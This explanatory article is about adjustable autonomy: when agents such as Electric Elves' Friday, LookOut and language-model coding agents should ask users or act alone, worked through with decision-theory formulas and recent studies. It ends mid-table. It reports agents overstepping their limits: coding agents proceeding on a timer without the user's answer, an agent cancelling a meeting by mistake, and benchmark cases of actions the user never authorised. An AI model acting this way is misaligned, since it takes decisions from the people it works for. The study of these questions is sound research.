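# Learning user preference models to decide when an adjustable-autonomy system should defer to humans

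## What an adjustable-autonomy system has to decide

Adjustable autonomy is a system's ability to change, while running, which decisions it makes itself and which it passes to a person. For example, a scheduling assistant might move most meetings on its own but check with its owner before changing a job interview. The idea developed in work on robots, spacecraft and office software. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) expected that a Mars crew would want to control rovers and life-support systems in more or less detail depending on the situation. Two decades later, in *Adjustable autonomy*, Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019) reviewed 171 research papers.

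A transfer of control moves the right to make one decision from the agent to the user, or back. An agent defers when it leaves a decision to the user, either by asking and waiting or by handing over the task. Deferring does not guarantee a decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) allows for a user who answers late, answers badly, or does not know the decision is now theirs because the question is in an unread email.

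The usual alternative to adjustable autonomy is a fixed level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. A recent scale, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five levels named after the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A fixed level can still contain exceptions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform where AI agents run scientific computing jobs, the default level lets an agent edit files inside the user's project freely, but the agent must ask before it writes elsewhere in the home directory or submits any job. These rules stay the same whether or not the user is available and however often the user has approved the same action, whereas an adjustable system can change when the agent must ask.

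Either the human or the agent can adjust the level of autonomy. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) let the human operator control how autonomous each robot was, and left the robot some self-direction within each setting. An agent that adjusts its own autonomy needs some model of the person it might hand control to, which makes the problem much harder. Scerri and colleagues call the choice of whether and when to transfer control "arguably the fundamental research problem" of the field.

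### Friday and the meeting

Their own test case was Electric Elves, an office assistant made up of about fifteen software agents that ran around the clock at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from 1 June 2000. Nine of the agents were personal proxies, each for a different person and all named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. In *Electric Elves*, Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues describe the chores as rescheduling meetings, finding someone to present at the weekly research meeting, ordering lunch and tracking where people were.

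For the meeting chore, Friday tracks its user's location through the calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS device outside it. Suppose a meeting starts at 3:00 and the user is still across town at 2:50. Friday can message the user's phone or handheld organiser to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let the others start. It can wait. It can also act alone, by telling the other participants' Fridays that its user will or will not attend, by postponing the meeting for everyone, or by cancelling it.

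Each of these options has a drawback. If Friday wrongly announces that the user is not coming, the meeting may go ahead without someone who was needed. A postponement disrupts every participant's day, and Scerri and colleagues estimate that the disruption is about ten times greater for a full lecture room at five on a Friday afternoon than for an informal chat between colleagues. A question carries an interruption cost, the time and attention it takes from the user. While nobody decides, a wait cost builds up, because people are sitting in a room not knowing whether to begin.

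Scerri and colleagues describe the general problem using six elements: an agent, a joint activity, the agent's role in that activity, the coordination constraints that tie the role to everyone else's, a decision, and the set of people or agents able to make it. For Friday, the joint activity is the meeting, the role is getting its user there on time, the constraint is that everyone attends at the same moment, the decision is whether the user will attend as scheduled, and the set has two members, the user and Friday. The agent has to choose the transfers of control and changes to the coordination constraints, such as a delay, that give the best expected result for the whole team. It has to consider the whole team because, although Friday works for one person, a bad choice wastes the afternoon of eight others.

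### Four things to estimate

To choose well, Friday may have to estimate four separate things about the situation. They are easy to confuse because a single question to the user can help Friday estimate all four.

An adjustable-autonomy system has to decide, among other things, which outcome the user wants. A user stuck in traffic might want a meeting delayed by fifteen minutes, or might be glad to miss it. Friday has to guess from little evidence, and sometimes it lacks a fact that only the user can supply.

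The system also has to decide whether the user wants to make the decision themselves. If so, the agent may need to ask even when it has every fact it needs. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for testing language-model agents, distinguishes missing information, as when an agent asks which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means, from missing permission, as when it asks whether it may permanently delete a file. In one pair of scenarios, the agent is about to make the same calendar edit, once after the instruction "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" and once after a request only to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back. The facts are the same in both, but only the first request authorizes the edit.

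People disagree about where that authority ends. Pochampally had three computer-science students label every scenario, and they were unanimous on only 79 of the 156. Across the twelve pairs that varied what the user had asked for, the share of votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the instruction no longer covered the action, so about half the votes still allowed the agent to do something the user hadn't requested. Three students judging imaginary users provide limited evidence about real ones. But if their disagreement is roughly typical, a single rule about when to ask will annoy some users and alarm others, which is the basic argument for learning when to ask each user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, similarly found that software practitioners' permission decisions varied with the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. It recommends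 that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

The system also has to consider whether and when the user will answer. Scerri and colleagues report that Friday's users took an average of five minutes to reply to a dialog box on their workstation, an hour to reply to a message on a handheld organiser, and about two days to answer a question about giving a research presentation. If a meeting starts in ten minutes, a reply that takes an hour comes too late, even if the user would have liked to be consulted.

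Finally, the system has to judge who would decide better. For Friday, this is usually the user, who knows their own intentions. Scerri and colleagues treat the user's decision as roughly as good as Friday's in some cases and ten times as valuable in others, depending mostly on how serious a mistake would be, and they assume that any answer the user gives is correct. That assumption is fair for someone's own plans for the next quarter of an hour but much weaker elsewhere. Handing a decision to a person does not by itself improve it. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks.

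The user preference model estimates which outcome the user wants and whether the user wants to decide in person. The user response model estimates whether, when and how accurately the user will answer. To judge who would decide better, the agent compares the user's expected accuracy with its own.

An agent should keep these estimates separate because a single "confidence" number could not distinguish the following situations. Suppose Friday is 95% sure that its user would choose a fifteen-minute delay, but the division director is attending and the user likes to handle the director personally. Friday should probably ask, even though it would learn almost nothing from the answer. If the user is happy to leave the choice to Friday, but Friday has no idea whether the user is coming, the question is worth asking just for the information. If the user is on a plane and unlikely to reply, there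 may be no point in asking in either case.

Of the 50 works on human-AI collaboration that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 10 model uncertainty about the human. Methods for estimating how sure a system should be of its own predictions are much more developed than methods for estimating anything about the person.

### The planning vocabulary

An adjustable-autonomy system needs both estimates and a way to choose an action from them. The standard way uses a few ideas from decision theory.

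*Expected utility* is the average value of an action over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Say Friday puts the chance that its user arrives on time at 70%. Announcing "on time" is worth 10 if it turns out true and −20 if the others end up waiting, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If a short delay is worth 4 either way, Friday should delay. At 90% the announcement is worth 7, and Friday should make it. (The numbers are invented, and choosing real ones is a large part of the work.)

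A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, extends this to choices that unfold over time. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. One state for Friday might be "five minutes to the meeting, user in the office, question sent, no reply yet". If Friday waits, the process moves either to a state with a reply or to one without. Scerri and colleagues assume that replies arrive at a constant rate. Under that assumption, their averages imply that a user at a workstation has about a 63% chance of answering in the next five minutes, and a user with only a handheld about 8%. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as how often the meeting has already slipped.

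A *policy* is a rule that names the action to take in every state. Chalupsky and colleagues give an example produced by their MDP. If the user has not arrived five minutes before a meeting starts, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still missing at the start, Friday waits. If the user is still missing five minutes after that, Friday delays the meeting by fifteen minutes. Friday therefore has one rule, set in advance, for both deferring to the user and taking the decision back ten minutes later.

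*Lookahead* means valuing an action partly by the position it leaves the agent in later. At 2:30 the user is at a desk and would probably answer a question within minutes. By 2:50 the user may be in a car with the handheld, making a prompt reply much less likely. This favors asking early. But people can judge more accurately whether they will make a meeting when it is close, as Scerri and colleagues note, so an early answer is less useful. The immediate drawbacks of asking may be the same at both times, and an agent that compared only those would rate the two times equally.

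The remaining idea is *partial observability*, which means the agent cannot see everything its choice depends on. Suppose two users are at their desks at 2:58, one about to leave for a meeting and the other planning to skip it. Friday's sensor readings are the same for both. A fuller model, a partially observable MDP, would keep a probability for each hidden possibility and update it as evidence came in. Friday's designers used a simpler method, treating the user's location as a stand-in for intention, because someone away from the department shortly before a meeting is unlikely to be on time. This shortcut is sensible, but it cannot distinguish between the two users at their desks.

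### From LookOut to language-model agents

Friday's closest predecessor, LookOut, also worked on calendars. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software in which the user and an automated service can each take the lead, and illustrates them with LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment. It chose among these by expected utility, using a threshold rule that compared asking one question with taking one action.

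LookOut served one person at one workstation. If the user ignored its question, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, with little harm done. Scerri and colleagues studied the problem in teams, where one user's silence delays other people. They objected that earlier systems committed to a single choice, either acting or handing over and waiting, and they designed their agents to plan for the possibility that the user never replies.

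Language-model agents have brought both strands back. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. It also stops on its own, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) categorizes the reasons, using Claude to classify a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to seek approval before acting in 11%. Most of these are questions about which outcome the user wants. The approval figure may understate how often permission is at issue, since Claude Code's built-in prompts already handle many permission requests.

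Newer designs also distinguish between asking the user a question and notifying them. The robot system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) has one tool that asks a question and waits for the answer, and another that sends a notice and continues working. It stores settled answers as standing preferences to avoid repeating questions. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) name Horvitz's and Scerri's work as forerunners. They study several agents that share one person, who is only intermittently available and answers at most one question at a time. An agent in their model can keep working while it waits for an answer, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

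The range of decisions has changed more than the logic for deciding when to defer. Friday's designers applied this reasoning to four decisions they chose in advance: whether the user would make it to a meeting, whether the user was willing to take on an open role, when to close the bidding for that role, and what to order for lunch. An agent with access to someone's files, email and credit card has no such list. Before it can estimate anything about a decision, it has to recognize that the user might want to make that decision themselves.

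## Weighing one question against one action

In the simplest case, an agent has recognized a decision that its user might want to make, and it weighs one question against one action, knowing that the user will reply at once. The agent should ask when the value of information exceeds the interruption cost. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without one, before subtracting the interruption cost. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies the timing of questions in long tasks, traces the concept to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

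Suppose Friday predicts that its user wants the meeting delayed rather than cancelled, and the prediction is right with probability p. A right action gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 30, and asking a question loses 2. The expected value of acting is 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30. If the user always answers correctly, the value of asking is 10 − 2 = 8, whatever p is. So Friday should act without asking only when 40p − 30 > 8, or p > 0.95.

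Calculating the value of information gives the same result. An answer raises the expected outcome from 40p − 30 to 10, a gain of 40(1 − p), which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the difference in value between a right and a wrong action. The answer is worth 4 at 90% confidence, so Friday should ask, but only 1.2 at 97%, so Friday should act.

More generally, if asking the question reduces value by c and a right action is worth s more than a wrong one, the agent should act without asking when its probability p of being right exceeds 1 − c/s. If a wrong action has a value of −2, s is 12 and the threshold falls to about 0.83. If a wrong action has a value of −30 but asking reduces value by 6, perhaps because the user is giving a talk, s is 40 and the threshold is 0.85.

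This is why a fixed confidence threshold is wrong across decisions with different stakes. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for every decision. At 92% confidence with a mistake costing 30, the agent acts, even though an answer is worth 3.2 and the question costs only 2. At 88% confidence with a mistake costing 2, it asks, even though the question costs 2 and the answer is worth only 1.44. Raising the threshold leads to more needless questions, and lowering it leads to more actions taken when the agent should have asked. One threshold suits two decisions only if c/s is the same in both.

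An answer also has no value unless it could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from planning a candy blend. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the planner gains nothing by asking. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so asking about it has value.

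### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Friday's meeting needs a decision either way, but LookOut can also leave the user alone, so Horvitz begins with the choice between acting and doing nothing. The user either wants to schedule something or does not, and LookOut either acts or does not, which gives four outcomes, each with a utility. Let a be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user wants the service, and b the loss from acting when the user does not. The two choices have equal expected utility when the probability that the user wants the service is b/(a + b), and LookOut should act above that threshold. If acting is worth 10 when the user wants the service and −30 when the user does not, as before, and doing nothing is worth 0, the threshold is 0.75.

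Horvitz then adds a third option, dialog, with its own two utilities. If asking a question lowers utility by 2, asking is worth 8 when the user wants the service and −2 when they don't, or 10p − 2 on average. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and act when it is higher. The upper threshold is slightly lower than Friday's 0.95 because a "no" leaves LookOut with nothing useful to do, which makes its question worth less. If asking lowered utility by more than 7.5, it would not be the best option at any probability.

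The thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted pop-up bothers them more. It falls when the screen is larger, because the pop-up is less of a nuisance, and when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if LookOut fails to help.

LookOut's probability came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Users could change the default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that such thresholds still imply utilities. In Friday's case, a user who sets the threshold at 0.95 and counts a question as a loss of 2 has implicitly put the difference between a right and a wrong action at 40.

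### Estimating the value of a question with a language model

LookOut had one goal to estimate, whereas the user of a language-model agent might want almost anything. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, published in January, use the language model itself to fill in the calculation. The agent starts with a list of possible intents θ, and the model gives each a probability b(θ). The value of acting now is that of the best available action a under those probabilities:

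V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

The agent then considers a few closed questions. For each question, the model predicts what the user would answer if each intent were the true one, and combining these predictions gives a probability for every answer. The agent adds each imagined answer y to the conversation and has the model estimate the intents again, giving new beliefs b_y. The value of question q is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

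VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, reads the real answer, and repeats until no question is worth its cost.

Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In the first, the agent guesses which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for a reward of 1. In the second, it works out which of 15 diseases a patient has, for a reward of 10. In the third, it sees five of a traveller's past flight choices and picks the next flight from three options. In the fourth, it shops online from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". The four baselines were to never ask, to ask a fixed number of questions, to prompt the model to ask when it was unsure, and to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

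Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, with gains of up to 1.36 utility points. The largest gain was with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined. The published totals are consistent with a combined score for ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would make the maximum 20.

| Cost per question | Best tuned baseline | Value of information | Difference |
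|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 (always ask five) | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never ask) | −0.96 | −0.96 |

A designer would have to retune the baseline whenever the cost changed, because the best baseline differs from row to row. The value-of-information method needs no retuning, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. For the same model, games and cost of 0.05, the paper's appendix lists 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for the best baseline, a gain of only 0.26. The bottom row is also odd because an agent that could always stop should not, with accurate estimates, expect to do worse than never asking. The language model most likely overestimated how much its questions would help.

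Two games show how stakes affect when an agent should stop asking questions. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the diagnosis game, a rule of asking until 90% confident stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease. The value-of-information agent estimated the value of continuing at 0.70, asked thirteen questions in total and identified the right disease. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the right animal at 55% confidence, while the confidence rule asked seventeen.

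Dong and colleagues chose the penalty for asking the user a question themselves, fixing it at between 0.01 and 0.20 per question. In the shopping task, a perfect purchase scores 1, so at a penalty of 0.05, twenty questions cancel it out. Shoppers might set the penalty much higher or lower, which would change how many questions the system should ask. They describe the fixed penalty as a simplification that research with users should refine.

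### When the user can correct the agent afterwards

In those experiments the conversation ends after the agent acts once, but often the user can say that the result is wrong. Suppose Friday does the right thing after being corrected, but having to notice and correct the mistake reduces the value to the user from 10 to 7. Acting is then worth 10p + 7(1 − p), which is more than the 8 from asking whenever p exceeds one third.

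*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) builds this possibility into its method, REVOIR. The method models the conversation as a cooperative game in which the user has a hidden intent and the agent shares the user's reward. The user opens with a request and answers any questions. In one version of the game, the agent's first action ends the conversation. In the other, the user can accept the action or correct it.

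At each turn, REVOIR has a language model propose possible user intents in ordinary language (five in the question-answering experiments) and score how well each fits the conversation. It drafts an answer and up to five questions, then simulates the user's reply to each question under each intent. The value of asking is the expected result of acting after the reply, minus a penalty for the question and the reply. The value of acting is the expected result of acting now, plus what the agent could gain by trying again after a correction, minus a penalty for the correction. REVOIR asks only if asking has the higher value.

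In the main experiments on ambiguous questions, the user could read messages of up to 100 words and write up to 50 without penalty, and the penalty rose steadily beyond those limits. A typical question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, where the answer depends on which version the user means. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the limits raised to 300 and 150 words, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers scored slightly higher. The other methods needed more questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible.

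Other methods sometimes beat REVOIR. In the version without corrections, a method that sampled the same small model twenty times and took a vote scored 0.564 for correctness against REVOIR's best of 0.553, though it used more than three times as much text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when allowed to reason, beat all the interactive methods without asking any questions, by listing every actor who had played the part. The scoring did not penalize length, so this answer scored well even though many users would find it tiresome.

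The second domain was cooking in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences after about two questions. A model that Patel and colleagues had trained specifically for asking questions satisfied 43% after 9.5 of them, and one that always asked satisfied 51% after 22. An agent that knew the preferences from the start satisfied 65.5%, so perfect questioning would have improved REVOIR's result by only about 10 percentage points.

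All the users in these experiments were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their question-answering simulator against people. The people agreed with its verdict on the final answer in 72 of 89 cases, but endorsed only 8 of its 18 rejections. Tang and colleagues recruited 19 people to answer a planning agent's questions and review its plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. REVOIR's simulated users always write a correction that clarifies what they meant. Real corrections are probably less helpful, which would make acting first less attractive than these results suggest.

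### Can a language model supply the probabilities?

If asking carries no penalty, a question cannot lower the expected result, because the agent can always do what it would have done without the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and predicts the user's answers with the right probabilities. Language models do neither exactly, and in Dong and colleagues' tests their probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where mistakes were more serious. How the agent represents its beliefs also matters. Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 35% of preferences in the kitchen when it weighed complete preference profiles, and 51.5% when it kept a separate probability for each preference.

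A simpler design would tell the model the penalties and let it decide. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with seven open-weight models, which could answer a question or consult an expert. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored −0.5, while answering alone could not score below 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 did so more than half the time, though others rarely did. When given accuracies and penalties, the seven models chose the better option in at most 69% of trials. When given the two expected scores, they chose it in at least 83%, so they were much better at comparing the scores than at calculating them.

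Moving the calculation outside the model helps. You et al. applied an expected-score rule to the models' existing answers and gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. But a version that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in the particular question did just as well. Much of the benefit therefore came from doing the arithmetic properly, and almost none from the models' ability to predict which questions they would get wrong.

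Calculating the right confidence threshold helps less when a model is overconfident. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). Models barely declined more often as the penalty rose. Applying the threshold to their stated confidence improved all ten models' scores on a very hard exam, but with penalties of 10 or more, all ten still scored worse than if they had declined every question. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and typically differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

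Recalibration, which adjusts stated confidence to match measured accuracy, is the usual remedy, but it may not transfer to other questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, recalibrated small open models on one set of trivia questions and applied a 0.75 confidence threshold to another. This did worse than telling the models to answer or write "I abstain". Confidence can still affect what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) got Gemma 3 27B to follow a stated threshold, but only after testing twenty paraphrases of the instruction.

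Models left to choose their own questions have a similar weakness. Tang and colleagues used an optimization solver to calculate which missing facts would change the best plan, then paired them with similar-sounding facts that would not. One of the four recent models they tested, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions. Before submitting a first plan, the other three, including GPT-6.1 Sol, uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not. The solver gives nearly ideal estimates of a question's value, but only because the planning problem has a known objective, which an assistant deciding whether to cancel a meeting lacks.

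### What the one-step rule leaves out

Even with perfect numbers, valuing one question at a time can miss useful combinations of questions. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a 25-minute limit on passengers' rides doesn't change the best plan when the agent has only the written records, but it does once the agent also has the day's other facts. An agent that looks one question ahead would therefore assign no value at the start to asking about the limit. For the same reason, the rule doesn't count an answer's benefit to later decisions.

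The rule also leaves out the user's wish to decide in person unless someone assigns it a value. Suppose bypassing the user subtracts d from the value of acting, even when Friday chooses correctly. If Friday is certain, acting is worth 10 − d and asking is still worth 8. If d is greater than 2, Friday should ask however confident it is, as in the case of the division director. A model that estimates only which outcome the user wants cannot estimate d.

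Finally, the rule assumes an immediate reply, which Friday's users often did not give.

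## Planning a sequence of handovers

At 3:00, the agent Friday's user has not arrived for a meeting, so Friday asks the user whether the others should start. The user is driving and does not reply. An agent that can only choose between asking and acting is now stuck waiting for an answer while eight people sit in a room. If it had acted alone, it would have been guessing at something the user knew. Scerri and colleagues ran an early version of Friday that waited indefinitely in this situation. They then made it act alone after five minutes, and it cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake.

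Their solution was to have the agent plan, before it asks, what to do if the human doesn't answer. A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of handovers, time limits and delays that the agent follows until someone makes the decision. Scerri and colleagues write strategies as strings of letters. H hands the decision to the human, A has the agent decide, and D changes the arrangements with the rest of the team, for instance by postponing the meeting. So H(5)A means "ask, wait five minutes, then act", and HDA means "ask, delay the meeting, then act". If a string gives no times, the agent takes each step at the time with the best expected result.

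The two shortest strategies are to act alone (A) or to ask the user and wait (H), and LookOut's choices amount to these two. Longer strategies can start with either the agent or the user. Under ADAH, an agent that may be too busy to decide in time first tries to decide, delays the meeting if it has to, tries again, and only then asks the user.

The agent has to evaluate the whole sequence because the value of each step depends on what follows. Handing a decision to someone who knows the answer but is often away is much less risky if the agent can take the decision back. An agent that adds another short delay each time nobody responds may annoy everyone more than one that plans a single long delay at the start.

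### The expected utility of a strategy

Scerri and colleagues' model has four parts. Decision quality is the expected value of a decision, given the chance and seriousness of a mistake. It is written Q_U(t) if the user decides at time t and Q_A(t) if the agent does. The response probability p(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment after the question. The wait cost W(t) is the total loss from leaving the decision unmade until t. It never falls, and it stops rising at some deadline, when all the harm has been done. A delay has a value v, the number of minutes of waiting it offsets, and a one-off penalty k for the inconvenience to everyone whose schedule changes.

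If the agent acts at once, the expected utility is simply

EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0)

If it asks and waits, the expected utility is an average over all the times at which the reply might come:

EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ p(t) [Q_U(t) − W(t)] dt

If it asks and then takes the decision back at time T, the average covers only replies before T, and the agent's own decision covers the rest:

EU(HA) = ∫₀^T p(t) [Q_U(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

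A delay changes the wait cost from the moment s when the agent makes it. By a later time t, the team has lost

C(t) = W(s) + [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] + k

W(s) is what the team had already lost before the delay, which the delay cannot recover. The bracket is what it loses afterwards, on a clock set back by v minutes. If Friday postpones a 3:00 meeting by fifteen minutes at 3:00, the wait cost then grows as slowly as it did at 2:45. For "ask, delay, keep waiting, then act", or HDHA, the agent uses W(t) for replies that come before the delay and C(t) for everything after it:

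EU(HDHA) = ∫₀^s p(t) [Q_U(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫ₛ^T p(t) [Q_U(t) − C(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − C(T)]

None of these formulas includes the interruption cost. Scerri and colleagues add it only in the full planning model, which assigns a higher cost to a message sent to a phone than to a dialog box on a workstation.

### When to take the decision back

Suppose that the user replies at a constant rate r, so that the mean reply time is 1/r, and that both decision qualities stay fixed. Friday has asked and has heard nothing by time T. If it waits a moment longer, dt, a reply arrives with probability r dt and improves the decision by Q_U − Q_A. Over the same moment the wait cost rises by W′(T) dt. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the expected gain is larger, and if the wait cost keeps accelerating, Friday should take the decision back when

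W′(T) = r (Q_U − Q_A)

Differentiating EU(HA) with respect to T gives the same condition.

For example, suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 6, the wait cost is exp(0.2t) − 1 with t in minutes, and the mean reply time is 5 minutes, so r is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The wait cost rises at 0.2 exp(0.2t) per minute, which reaches 0.8 after about 6.9 minutes. The probability that the user has replied by then is 75%. The expected value of asking the user and taking the decision back at that point if there is no reply is about 7.6, compared with 6 for acting at once. If Friday never took the decision back, and the wait cost stopped rising after an hour, the expected value would be −2.

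With a mean reply time of 60 minutes, the right-hand side falls to about 0.07. The wait cost is already rising at 0.2 per minute when the meeting is due to start, so Friday should not ask at all. The break-even point in this example is a mean reply time of 20 minutes.

Slow replies also reduce the value of a question that is still worth asking. An instant answer would gain 4 points here, so a 2-point penalty for interrupting would leave a net gain of 2. With five-minute replies the gain is only 1.6 points, so with the same penalty Friday should act without asking.

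The best time limit depends heavily on how bad the agent's decision would be. The table uses the same five-minute mean reply time and adds a case where Friday's own decision is worth −30 on average, perhaps because its only remaining option is to cancel.

| Friday takes the decision back after | Expected value if its decision is worth 6 | Expected value if its decision is worth −30 |
|---|---|---|
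| 0 minutes (never asks) | 6.0 | −30.0 |
| 1 minute | 6.5 | −22.9 |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 | −5.7 |
| 6.9 minutes | 7.6 | −1.4 |
| 18.4 minutes | 6.2 | 5.3 |

A five-minute limit is nearly perfect in the middle column but loses 11 points in the right-hand column. Scerri and colleagues identify the same problem in their early version of Friday. Its fixed limit worked well when the user and the agent would decide about equally well, but very badly when the user's decision was worth ten times as much as the agent's.

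Coding agents have brought back the fixed time limit. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, its agent Devin shows the user a plan and by default starts work after thirty seconds without a reply, although the user can click a button to make it wait. Google's agent, Jules, approves its own plan on a timer if the user navigates away, which *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* presents as a convenience because there is "no need to babysit". *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) complains that Claude Code asked a programmer which approach to take, then picked one and carried on when no answer came within 60 seconds. This happened three times while the programmer was still thinking. Claude Code no longer does this by default, and users who want a time limit can set it to one, five or ten minutes.

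Sixty seconds was far too short for that programmer under the take-back rule, because the programmer was about to reply and nobody else was waiting. For someone who has gone to bed and wants the work finished by morning, even sixty seconds is longer than necessary. A short limit is easier to defend when the user can undo the result, as they often can with code, because the option to undo narrows the gap between the agent's decision and the user's.

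The constant reply rate is a simplification too. Silence is evidence about where the user is, so an agent that does not know the user's location should lower its estimate of the reply rate as the minutes pass. Suppose Friday assigns equal probability to its user being at a desk, with a mean reply time of 5 minutes, or away, with a mean of 60. After five minutes of silence, the probability that the user is at the desk has fallen to 29%. If Friday applies the same rule but recalculates the reply rate at each moment, it should take the decision back after about 2.7 minutes instead of 6.9.

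### When to add a delay

At the 6.9-minute mark, Friday can also put the meeting off by fifteen minutes and leave the question open. Setting aside the 3 points the team has already lost, acting at that moment is worth 6 points. Delaying, waiting another fifteen minutes and then acting is worth 9.2, minus the points lost by moving the meeting. So Friday should delay if moving the meeting loses the team less than 3.2 points, as it might for a chat between two colleagues but not for a full lecture room.

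Scerri and colleagues state three lemmas about which steps belong in a strategy. Lemma 1 covers strategies that end with a person in control. Adding a final A improves such a strategy if and only if, at some time before the deadline, the expected further cost of waiting exceeds the difference in quality between that person's decision and the agent's. Taking back control is therefore more likely to help when the cost of waiting rises quickly, when the user rarely replies, or when the agent decides nearly as well as the user.

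The lemma also implies that if the wait cost rises steadily instead of accelerating, and the reply rate is constant, an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back. Suppose the wait cost in the example rises by 0.5 every minute. Another minute of waiting then gains about 0.8 and loses 0.5, however long Friday has already waited. The total loss may become large, but Friday can't recover it by taking the decision back, so its choice at minute forty is the same as at minute one.

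According to Lemma 2, adding a delay improves a strategy if and only if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the cost of the delay. The reduction is largest when the user is moderately likely to reply soon, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and a user on a plane won't reply even with it.

According to Lemma 3, for any number of delays, there is some combination of wait cost, response probability and decision quality for which the optimal strategy contains exactly that many. In practice, the number is limited because each postponement of the same meeting irritates people more than the last, and because, if the wait cost is accelerating, the first delay slows its growth and so makes another delay less useful.

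Together the lemmas imply that no single strategy is best in every situation, and that a more elaborate strategy is not always better, even in a team. If the conditions for adding a take-back or a delay are not met, the agent should either ask and wait, or just act.

### Which strategies come out best

Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of four strategies for Friday's meetings from their estimates of reply times and the quality of each party's decisions. They assumed that the harm from waiting grew exponentially and that the user stayed in one place.

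| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user takes an active part | | | | |
| In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
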